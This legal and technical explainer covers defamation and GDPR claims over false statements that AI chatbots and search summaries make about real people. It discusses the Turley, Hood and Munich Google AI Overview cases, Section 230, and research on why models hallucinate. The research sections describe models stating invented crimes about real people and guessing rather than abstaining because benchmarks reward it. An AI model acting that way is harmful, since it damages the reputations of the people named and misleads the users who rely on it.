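# Defamation and Data-Accuracy Law Applied to False Statements AI Models Make About Real People

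## False statements about real people and the two kinds of law that apply

AI search summaries and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes make damaging false statements about real people and companies. They may invent a conviction or a lawsuit. A false statement that a model generates and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Two bodies of law offer the person concerned some recourse. Defamation law covers the communication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Data protection law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected. Both predate ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and courts and regulators are still working out how they apply to AI-generated text.

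### Two early incidents

By March 2023, members of the public had told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Hood was actually the whistleblower in that scandal. As chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, he had discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. ChatGPT also falsely stated that he had spent 30 months in jail. Hood later told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, and that some of them had every name, date and place right before the text reached the prison term.

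Prakash (2023) reported in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* that Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in late March, giving the company 28 days to correct the errors or face a defamation suit. By Hood's account, OpenAI ignored the letter at first. After several reminders, it pointed to a disclaimer on its website about ChatGPT's reliability. It also changed ChatGPT so that the newer version described his role correctly and the older one returned an error message when users asked about his past. Those changes reduced the damages he could hope to win, while a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. Hood never went beyond the legal notice, although Binns and Edwards (2024) write in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that he sued.

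In the other incident, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with newspaper quotations. ChatGPT named Jonathan Turley, supposedly of Georgetown University, as one example. It quoted a Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018 about a complaint that he had tried to touch a student on a class trip to Alaska. Turley (2023) responded in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that he had never taught at Georgetown, had never taken students on a trip of any kind in 35 years of teaching, and had never faced such an accusation from anyone. The newspaper found no such article.

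Volokh concluded that three of the five examples appeared to be false, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023). When the paper's reporters put his question to Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, Bing repeated the accusation and listed among its sources an opinion piece in which Turley had denied it. His public denial, the natural remedy for someone with a newspaper column, seems to have supplied material for another false answer.

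### Three kinds of falsehood

In Turley's case, the model had no document to work from and invented an accusation, and a source for it, from patterns learned in training. A model can also misreport a document that the user supplies. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation. The answer described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement, though Walters had no part in the case. An AI search summary can merge two people or firms. Bing combined the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, joining them with the word "However".

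These categories overlap. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, so its "summary" was also invented. The distinction still matters in court because it affects who could have caught the error. Riehl had the real complaint and established within about ninety minutes that the answer was untrue, whereas people reading the claims about Turley had no document to check them against.

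A company that runs a search engine can check an AI summary against the web pages it is based on. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, took this into account when it granted two publishing companies an interim injunction against Google in May 2026. Google's AI Overview had linked the publishers to scams and to firms they had no connection with, citing a law firm's warning about a different business. Google plans to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

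### What a defamation claimant has to show

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) states that a defamation claimant in the United States must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the claimant to a third party, that the defendant was at fault in doing so, and that the statement harmed the claimant's reputation.

Lawyers call the communication "publication", although it requires only one reader other than the person the statement is about. A man who looks himself up and reads that he is a fraudster has no defamation claim on that output alone if nobody else sees it, however false it is. Claimants also need a record of what appeared, because the same question may produce a different answer an hour later. The Munich publishers relied on emails with copies of the summaries attached and on a printout of a results page.

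The statement must also be one of fact, meaning that evidence could prove or disprove it. Opinions get more protection, but not unlimited protection. LG München I treated the line that the publishers were known for dubious business practices as an opinion but still prohibited it, because it rested mainly on a nonexistent link to other firms. The statement must be about the claimant as well. Google objected that its summary never named one publisher and mentioned the other only in brackets, but the court found both recognisable.

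Fault is the hardest part of defamation law to apply when a machine writes the statement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a company can be liable even if nobody there wrote the words, because the common law has never required a defendant to have written or spoken them. Liability instead falls on whoever publishes a defamatory statement, or continues to publish it, with the required state of mind. That seems right, but the difficulty is then deciding whether the company had that state of mind. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, also make the outcome depend on state of mind.

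False statements by AI models can cause concrete harm. Ridder (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that the Canadian fiddler lost a concert after a First Nation in Nova Scotia saw an AI Overview that called him a sex offender.

Countries divide the burden of proof in defamation cases differently. In the United States, the claimant carries nearly all of it. A private person must normally prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

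English law favours claimants more on both truth and fault. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that defamation there is a tort of strict liability, so a claimant need not show any intention to defame. Under section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013*, the defendant must show that the statement is substantially true. However, section 1 requires the claimant to show actual or likely serious harm to reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. Section 9 also bars a claim against a defendant domiciled outside the United Kingdom unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to bring it. This can be hard to show when the developer is American and the same statement may have appeared worldwide.

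German claimants rely on a right of personality, which the courts extend to companies. A court can order a defendant to stop making a statement without finding fault, and the Munich publishers asked only for such an order. The burden of proving truth depends on how damaging the statement is. In the Munich case, the AI Overview contained accusations that the publishers, among other things, demanded payment from customers who had already paid and ignored written enquiries. These were serious enough that Google had to make their truth credible. It relied on reviews by unknown users on rating websites and lost on this point. The publishers also objected to a claim that they worked with a debt-collection company. The court did not think this claim damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and the publishers had offered no evidence against it, so that part of their application failed.

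A developer that has to prove a statement true is at a disadvantage if it never checked the statement. This helps claimants less than it might seem to in the American cases because, according to Quinn Emanuel, the parties seldom dispute that the output was false and instead argue about fault.

### The GDPR in outline

Data protection law can apply to a statement about a person whether or not it affects their reputation. Binns and Edwards explain that the law covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. The controller owes the legal duties, including the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). The person concerned, called the data subject in the regulation, can demand rectification of inaccurate data under Article 16 and, in some circumstances, erasure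 under Article 17. Independent regulators enforce the rules, which spares the individual much of the cost of a private lawsuit.

A chatbot's developer is the obvious controller, though a business that builds the model into its own service may be one too. How far a controller's duties reach is disputed. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models do not themselves contain personal data. Binns and Edwards reject this argument because any data on a computer is an abstract representation until software turns it back into readable form.

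### What each law asks for and what it can deliver

Noyb, a European privacy organisation, filed a complaint seeking rectification because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for the person noyb represented. A defamation claim would fail because a wrong date of birth would hardly damage anyone's reputation. The GDPR, by contrast, requires personal data to be accurate, and the person need not show that anyone else read the output, that the developer was careless or that any harm followed.

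The GDPR, however, protects only natural persons. LG München I held that the two publishers could not use it, so they had to rely on German personality law.

The remedies differ too. A successful defamation claimant in England or the United States mostly wins money. English judges can also order the defendant to publish a summary of the judgment, or order a website's operator to remove a statement, but these powers suit a statement that stays in one place, and a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Binns and Edwards suspect that most victims care less about modest damages than about stopping the chatbot from repeating the falsehood to others, and they doubt that libel law can achieve this. The Munich injunction comes closer, since Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

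Rectification and erasure are aimed at future answers, and a regulator has more leverage than a lone claimant. The Italian authority briefly banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, partly because of inaccurate personal data. In principle, then, an individual in Europe who wants a correction should prefer the GDPR, and one who has lost a job or a contract should look to defamation. But a right to correction is only as useful as the developer's ability to correct the model, and Binns and Edwards are cautious about that ability.

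### Who can be liable, from the developer to the person who repeats

The developer trains the model, but another business may deploy it. Microsoft, for example, built OpenAI's technology into Bing, and Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for information provided by someone else, may affect which companies a claimant can hold liable. The user who asks the question normally just receives the statement and doesn't communicate it to anyone else.

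That changes once the user passes the answer on. The law firm Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who asks an AI platform about a college football player and reads that he was arrested for drunk driving. In fact, another player with the same name was arrested. The reporter prints the claim without checking it, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the platform.

The reporter cannot avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. Under English law's long-standing "repetition rule", it is no defence to prove that one only repeated what someone else had said, as the official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* explain. The campaign group Good Law Project says that people who repost a statement, and sometimes those who only link to it, can be liable as well as its author. In the United States the claimant would still have to prove fault, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects this to be easier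 against the user than against the developer. The chat log records what the user asked, what the chatbot answered and what the user did next.

Winning a lawsuit against the person who repeated a statement may still achieve little. Reuben Binns, who teaches at Oxford, found a quotation he did not recall giving on a website called The Enlightened Mindset. The website described him as a professor at Cambridge. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model made up the quotation. They think the website would be an unattractive defendant because it is probably abroad, its owners would be hard to identify, and it may have no money. A judgment against it also would not stop ChatGPT from producing the same words for someone else.

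## Why models state falsehoods about people, and how often

Language models generate fabricated claims, like the accusation against Jonathan Turley, by the same process that generates their correct answers.

### How a model writes a biography

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Researchers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. Given the beginning of a text, a base model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Software picks a word, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

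A town councillor's name might occur only twice in the training data, both times in the minutes of a meeting. If a user asks for her biography, the model assigns a high probability to a standard opening sentence, because the training data contain many biographies. The data don't include where or when she was born, but they make a place or a year very likely after the words "she was born in". The probability spreads over many towns, and the software picks one. That town makes a nearby university more probable, which makes some careers more probable. The finished biography is full and consistent, but the software never compared it with the facts. The question can also shape the story, since a text that fits Volokh's request for at least five examples names five professors.

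OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. It rarely misspells a word or leaves a bracket unclosed, because spelling and brackets follow patterns that recur throughout the data. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the model can't predict them the same way. OpenAI compares this to training an algorithm on labelled pet photographs, which can teach it to tell cats from dogs but not to predict a pet's birthday, however many examples it is given.

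### A lower bound on a base model's errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this intuition. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

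The argument connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training data and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any base model can serve as the judge: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that, even if the training data contain no errors at all,

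error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false, the misjudgement rate is the share of test items it classifies wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share in the source of the training data.

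The proof considers the two ways a judge can go wrong. If a falsehood scores above the threshold, the model also writes it with at least that probability, so these misjudgements turn directly into false output. If a true statement scores below the threshold, the model gives it too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must be on statements below the threshold. True statements are few and each can hold at most 1/|E| of it, so nearly all of it goes to falsehoods. The factor of two appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

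Pretraining keeps the gap δ small. If it were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made that adjustment already. The other correction is also small for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

A birthday that never appears in the training data is impossible to judge. To estimate how often a model will face such a question, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species, should expect about one in five of the next birds to belong to a new species. Facts that occur once in the training data are "singletons". For N training examples of arbitrary facts, meaning facts that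 no pattern predicts, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question.

Suppose the training data mention birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the base model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, close to the paper's rule of thumb of 20%. With one million mentions and the same s, the third term is 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls below 8%, so the rule of thumb is accurate only when the training data contain many mentions. It also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them.

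The bound applies to base models, and developers can avoid it. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, which the bound allows because the program is not calibrated and δ is therefore larger. The singleton bound also doesn't cover a model that looks things up, since that model has information beyond its N training examples. And the bound is uninformative for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a man has a criminal record, because with only one wrong answer, 2/|E| equals 2 and outweighs the other terms. It therefore explains invented dates, employers and book titles much better than it explains why a model would accuse someone of a crime.

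Not all errors come from rare facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, yet models have often invented references to them. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

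### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful and accurate. This stage could teach it to abstain when it has little data on a question. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests of AI models, called benchmarks, discourage abstaining. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a person's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than answering "I don't know." Of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score an abstention lower than an answer with factual errors.

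Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the team added a line to each question saying that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, so its earlier low error rate had come almost entirely from abstaining rather than from better recall.

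The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model that maximises its score should answer only then. At a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model should abstain. With a 90% chance, the expected score is 0.6 points. Setting t to zero gives the usual scoring, under which any guess is worth making.

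Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did correct answers, which gives a developer competing on accuracy a reason not to adopt the method.

The argument about incentives is convincing up to a point, but the evidence for it is indirect. The survey of benchmarks shows how tests award points, but not how strongly developers respond to them, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. The right confidence threshold for answering is also hard to choose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from an error depends on context, and getting a birthday wrong does less harm than falsely stating that someone was convicted of a crime. Legal liability would also penalize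 errors, but courts set the amount only after the error has occurred.

### Measured error rates for questions about people

OpenAI has its own benchmark for this, PersonQA, which consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. In an April 2025 system card, a document describing a developer's tests of its models, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions and its new o4-mini to 48%. The rate for the older o1 was 16%, according to a table of developers' published results in Anand (2025).

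In a later test with different facts, *FactNet* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, English questions about relations between people and organisations, without letting it search.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3, PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini, PersonQA | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, *FactNet* | 65.8% | 31.7% | 2.5% |

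For PersonQA, the last column is 100% minus the other two. Reports that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 were accurate, but o3 also gave more correct answers. It abstained far less, and most of its additional answers seem to have been wrong.

Figures for the newest models are harder to compare. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no PersonQA result. OpenAI instead tested the model on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. The company warns that these rates do not describe ordinary use, because the conversations are unusually error-prone. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid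 rare delay* (2026) that the card lacks proper explanations for some of its evaluations.

Other recent results cover facts in general, and abstention still accounts for much of the difference between models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, when answering from memory, abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the best factual recall of any model on AA-Omniscience, an independent benchmark, but ranked only 15th on avoiding wrong answers where it could have abstained. Claude Mythos Preview was cautious on a multilingual test, with 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "unsure", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests. Better recall therefore does not by itself protect the people a model writes about,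 and they may be worse off if the model answers more of the questions it used to decline.

Web search lowers the rates substantially. In an OpenAI chart of tests with browsing on, five models from the GPT-5 period and just before it had error rates below 6% on all three benchmarks, including FActScore, which checks biographies. FActScore rates are not directly comparable with PersonQA rates, because FActScore checks each claim in a biography separately. At a 5% error rate, a biography with 40 claims would contain two false ones on average. Even at 1%, about a third of such biographies would contain at least one false claim, if errors occur independently.

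People can also run such a test on themselves to learn what models write about them. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) checked what 29 models wrote about his own life, which he was well placed to verify. The test covers only one biography, so it cannot give a general error rate.

### Search results and confused names

A search-based system retrieves web pages and places passages from them in the model's input. The model still writes its answer by the same next-word process, but it is less likely to invent details because its input includes text about the person. The main risk of error is then in the choice of passages. A search for a name returns pages about everyone who shares it, and those pages rarely mention the others. When the model summarizes them together, it combines different people into a single biography. The errors about the two Battles and the Munich publishers fit this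 pattern.

Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, treat shared names as a separate cause of false personal data, alongside hallucination and outdated information. They also describe a case in which a chatbot identified the right person but mistook his role. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as a confessed child abuser, a con man who defrauded widows and an escapee from a psychiatric institution, and gave his address and phone number. Bernklau had reported on these crimes in court, so his name appeared near them in print as the author of the articles.

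Errors like these can be harder to notice than pure inventions, since the crime is real and the links work. Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search, the usual scoring still rewards guessing if the search finds no clear answer.

Search probably reduces the number of errors and makes a larger share of them confusion rather than invention. The size of this shift is uncertain because the evidence consists mostly of individual incidents. Even without search results, 34% of the models' errors in *FactNet*, across all types of fact, involved mixing up related entities, such as ones with similar names.

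### Obscure and famous people

The singleton bound implies that models should make more errors about people who seldom appear in their training data, and experiments support this. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises several earlier studies that found models more likely to fabricate information about subjects that were rarer in their training data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) made a more direct comparison by having models choose between two scientists. In all eight setups that gave only the names, error rates were lower when at least one scientist was in the top 1% for fame than when neither was. The rate was 5.11% rather than 10.87% for a GPT model at its high reasoning setting, and 27.80% rather than 38.36% for a DeepSeek model at its low one.

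The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the better known, so they were not simply picking the more famous name. The researchers attribute the errors to learned associations between a person and an institution, award or field, which can override the detail that decides the question. Such an association could also link a court reporter to the crimes he covered.

These tests probably understate the problem for private individuals. Benchmark makers need answers they can verify, so they tend to choose people with a public record, and even the lesser-known scientists have one. *PhantomBench* avoids this problem by testing models on things that do not exist, so any confident description must be false. Models treated these invented subjects much as they treated rare real ones.

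## Whether the statement is the company's own

Nobody wrote the accusation against Jonathan Turley before ChatGPT produced it. To hold a developer liable for such an accusation, a claimant has to show that it counts as the developer's own statement. The developer may answer that it only runs a machine that processes other people's text, and a US statute might support that defense.

### How Section 230 works

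Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that online services could carry other people's messages without being liable for each one. Its main provision bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". A defendant therefore has to show that it runs such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information.

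A chatbot's developer probably provides an interactive computer service under Section 230, because the definition covers almost any system that gives many users access to a server. A defamation claim also treats the developer as a publisher. Immunity then depends on whether someone else provided the information. A provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Two parties can both be providers of the same sentence, so a developer can't gain immunity just by naming another contributor.

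Courts use a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 federal appeals ruling, to decide when a company has contributed too much to content to keep its immunity. The website matched people who wanted to share a home. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to sort the listings. The court held that the site had no immunity for those questions, because it had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The site kept its immunity for a comments box where users could write whatever they liked. In a defamation case, the unlawful part is the false and damaging assertion, so immunity depends on who contributed that assertion.

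A company also keeps its Section 230 immunity after someone complains about a statement. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts with another man's phone number. The court held AOL immune even though the man had complained repeatedly. If Section 230 covered chatbot outputs, a developer could ignore every notice about a false statement without being liable to the victim.

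### The test applied to three outputs

ChatGPT's training data contained Turley's name, newspaper prose and reports about other professors, all written by other people. None of them had written that he touched a student on a trip to Alaska. That claim originated in the model's output, so under the *Roommates* test the developer contributed everything that made it defamatory. Volokh's request doesn't change this, because he asked for examples of harassment by professors but did not supply Turley's name or the story.

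A faithful summary of a false web page is much closer to what Section 230 protects. Suppose a blog falsely claims that a builder has a fraud conviction, and an AI search summary reports the claim, attributes it to the blog and links to it. The blogger provided the damaging claim, and shortening it did not make it any more false. A 2016 appeals ruling, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, would help the developer. Google's preview of a page of court decisions had put a man's name next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from the neighbouring case in the list. His own case involved no such crime. The court held Google immune because it had only excerpted someone else's text automatically.

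But Google had copied those words. If the blog says that police investigated the builder and the summary says that a court convicted him, the model added the conviction, and immunity should not cover it.

A user can also ask for the falsehood, for example by typing that a named neighbour stole from the church collection and requesting a news report about it. This is the developer's best case for immunity, because the accusation came from the user. That case weakens if the model adds an amount, a date and a quotation from a police officer, since such details can make the story more damaging and easier to believe. If only the user read the report, the neighbour would have a separate problem, because there would be no publication.

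### The arguments over immunity

The best textual argument for immunity comes from a seldom-quoted definition in Section 230, which protects providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or search, reorganise or translate it. Summarising web pages looks a lot like digesting them. Gray and Block (2024), in *Beyond the Search Bar*, describe chatbots as quasi search engines that gather and condense large amounts of data, which blurs the line between a service that links to content and one that creates it. A developer could argue that it would be odd for Google to be immune when it displays ten false pages but liable when it accurately reports what they contain.

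A related argument is that the model is a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter make this argument about software that helps advertisers write ads, reasoning that its output depends on the user's input and that it works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. They acknowledge that the court in *Bouck* did not follow this reasoning. The argument seems sound for the invented theft from the church, because the user supplied the lie, but it does little to help a developer whose model answered an innocent question by falsely accusing someone of a crime.

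Immunity also limits legal costs by ending a lawsuit before the expensive stages, which matters most to small companies. A firm with six employees can't afford to defend a claim over one bad answer the way a large developer can. *Generative AI Meets Section 230* (Cistulli, 2026) examines how reforming the statute could affect startups that build on generative AI.

Baughman (2026) argues against immunity in *Defamation by chatbot*. She represents Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over false statements by its AI tools, so she has a stake in the answer. She argues that people value generative AI because it produces new text, and that a statement that did not exist until the model wrote it cannot be information from a third party. Developers might reply that the model only remixes its training data. Baughman borrows Volokh's answer that people also speak by rearranging words they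 have heard or read before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel.

Her argument from consequences is harder to dismiss. Somebody defamed in an ordinary online post can't sue the platform but can, at least in theory, sue the person who wrote it. If a chatbot made up the accusation, it has no human author, so immunity for the developer would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

The case against immunity looks clearly stronger for invented accusations, because the remixing argument would protect almost any sentence in any language. The question is open for faithful summaries. Justice Neil Gorsuch's often-quoted remark fits this division better than either camp tends to admit. He made it in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this goes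 beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and that it is not protected. He then asked counsel to assume that this was right. Because he used the words of the statutory definition, his remark leaves open the possibility that a summary that only digests content is protected. The remark is not binding, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

### What defendants have pleaded

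Developers have so far made little use of Section 230. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the company moved to dismiss, arguing that the user knew the output was false and that the terms of use warned of errors, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google contested damages, publication and actual malice but did not argue Section 230, and it accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory (Adams, 2026). The judge denied the motion in July 2026 without taking a position on how defamation law should treat such outputs.

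We can only guess why developers have held back from invoking Section 230. They had other defences available, and a loss on Section 230 would set a precedent for later claimants to use. A developer that leaves the defence out of an early motion also doesn't necessarily waive it. Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI, and she named Wolf River Electric's suit against Google over an AI Overview as a case that tests the question.

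Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would remove Section 230's protection from claims involving generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. Broader proposals would let Section 230 expire. Baughman found in February 2026 that no federal legislation had emerged, and Cistulli was still writing about proposed reforms that June. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also go further than the problem requires, because it would remove protection when a model accurately summarizes someone else's lie as well as when it invents an accusation.

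### The Munich case

Germany has no equivalent of Section 230, but its courts have long treated search engines leniently. In May 2026, two Munich publishing companies won an interim injunction against Google in a case that tested whether this leniency extends to AI Overviews.

One claimant is a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop. The other, a company in the same group, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. Another search six days later produced different wording with the same message. Both summaries listed the features of the supposed scam, followed by advice on what to do about it.

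The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and e-mail on 2 February, demanding a binding promise to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints at that e-mail address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, a search still brought up much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

By the April hearing, the Overviews had changed to include an express warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. Google argued that this made an order unnecessary. LG München I disagreed because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old claims.

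The order bars eight claims about the first publisher and seven about the second, including claims that they lure customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, change names to avoid being traced, and fail to unlock digital content that customers have paid for. If Google breaches the order, the court can fine it up to €250,000 and, if it doesn't pay, order the detention of its managers. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany because EU rules provide for other member states to recognize such judgments.

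### Why the court treated the Overview as Google's own statement

In German law, a *Störer* is a person who interferes with someone else's right. A direct *Störer* does so through its own conduct, and an indirect one by contributing to what another person does. An order to stop does not punish or compensate, so a court can issue one without finding either kind of *Störer* at fault. Whether the *Störer* is direct or indirect affects when its duty to act begins.

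Google wanted the court to treat it as an indirect *Störer*. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine must act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a search engine operator normally has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, and that a general duty to check the pages could endanger search engines, without which the internet would be hard to use. Google said the publishers' complaint had shown no obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publishers had ties to the firms in question.

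The Munich judges gave several reasons for not extending the 2018 rule. The Overviews answered the query with wording and an outline found in none of the sources. More importantly, they contained claims that none of the linked pages made. No page connected the publishers with the dubious firms, not even the law firm's warning shown as the leading source. Only Google influences the algorithms, and it can compare an Overview with the underlying pages without contacting anyone. The feature is also not indispensable, because ordinary links already make the mass of information on the internet usable.

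A closer precedent was the Federal Court's 2013 ruling on autocomplete. The court held that suggested search terms are in principle Google's own content, because Google's program forms the combinations, but that Google is normally responsible only once it learns of a possible violation. The Munich court considered that an Overview, which answers the user's question, goes well beyond a suggestion that completes it.

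PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* traces the outcome to Google's use of its own words, claims found in no source, and the lack of any other remedy. Google's ability to check Overviews against their sources belongs with these grounds, because it answers the reason the Federal Court gave for sparing search engines. Software that makes this comparison could catch an invented link between two firms, but not a false claim that a source really makes.

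That limit matters because the ruling isn't confined to invented claims. Some of the forbidden claims, such as the one about unanswered enquiries, may have originated in customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted these too, because its wording did not appear in the reviews. On that reasoning, a company may be directly liable for an accurate paraphrase of someone else's false statement, which is the output most likely to be immune in the United States.

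The judges said that one might consider requiring Google to check an Overview only after somebody points out a possible violation. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. It remains unclear whether a company in Google's position is liable for an Overview that nobody has complained about. The judges did, however, refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations.

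**Users' duty to check.** Google argued that sensible users can see the links, know that AI makes mistakes and understand that they need to verify what they read. The court accepted that users could check but held that this does not excuse the statement. It relied on older cases about people who read only the front page of a newspaper, which held that a headline that makes a complete claim by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The Overviews also made complete claims, and nothing in their text suggested that they might be wrong. The judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if readers had to open every link to confirm it. That seems fair, since Google offers the feature as a way to save time.

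Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation of online services, a host that stores information for its users is not liable for it until it learns that the information is illegal. The court held that Google did not qualify for this exemption because it had done more than host. It also noted that Article 6 lets national courts order a provider to end a violation even when the exemption applies. Google would therefore probably have faced an injunction even as a host, although host status could still matter in a claim for damages.

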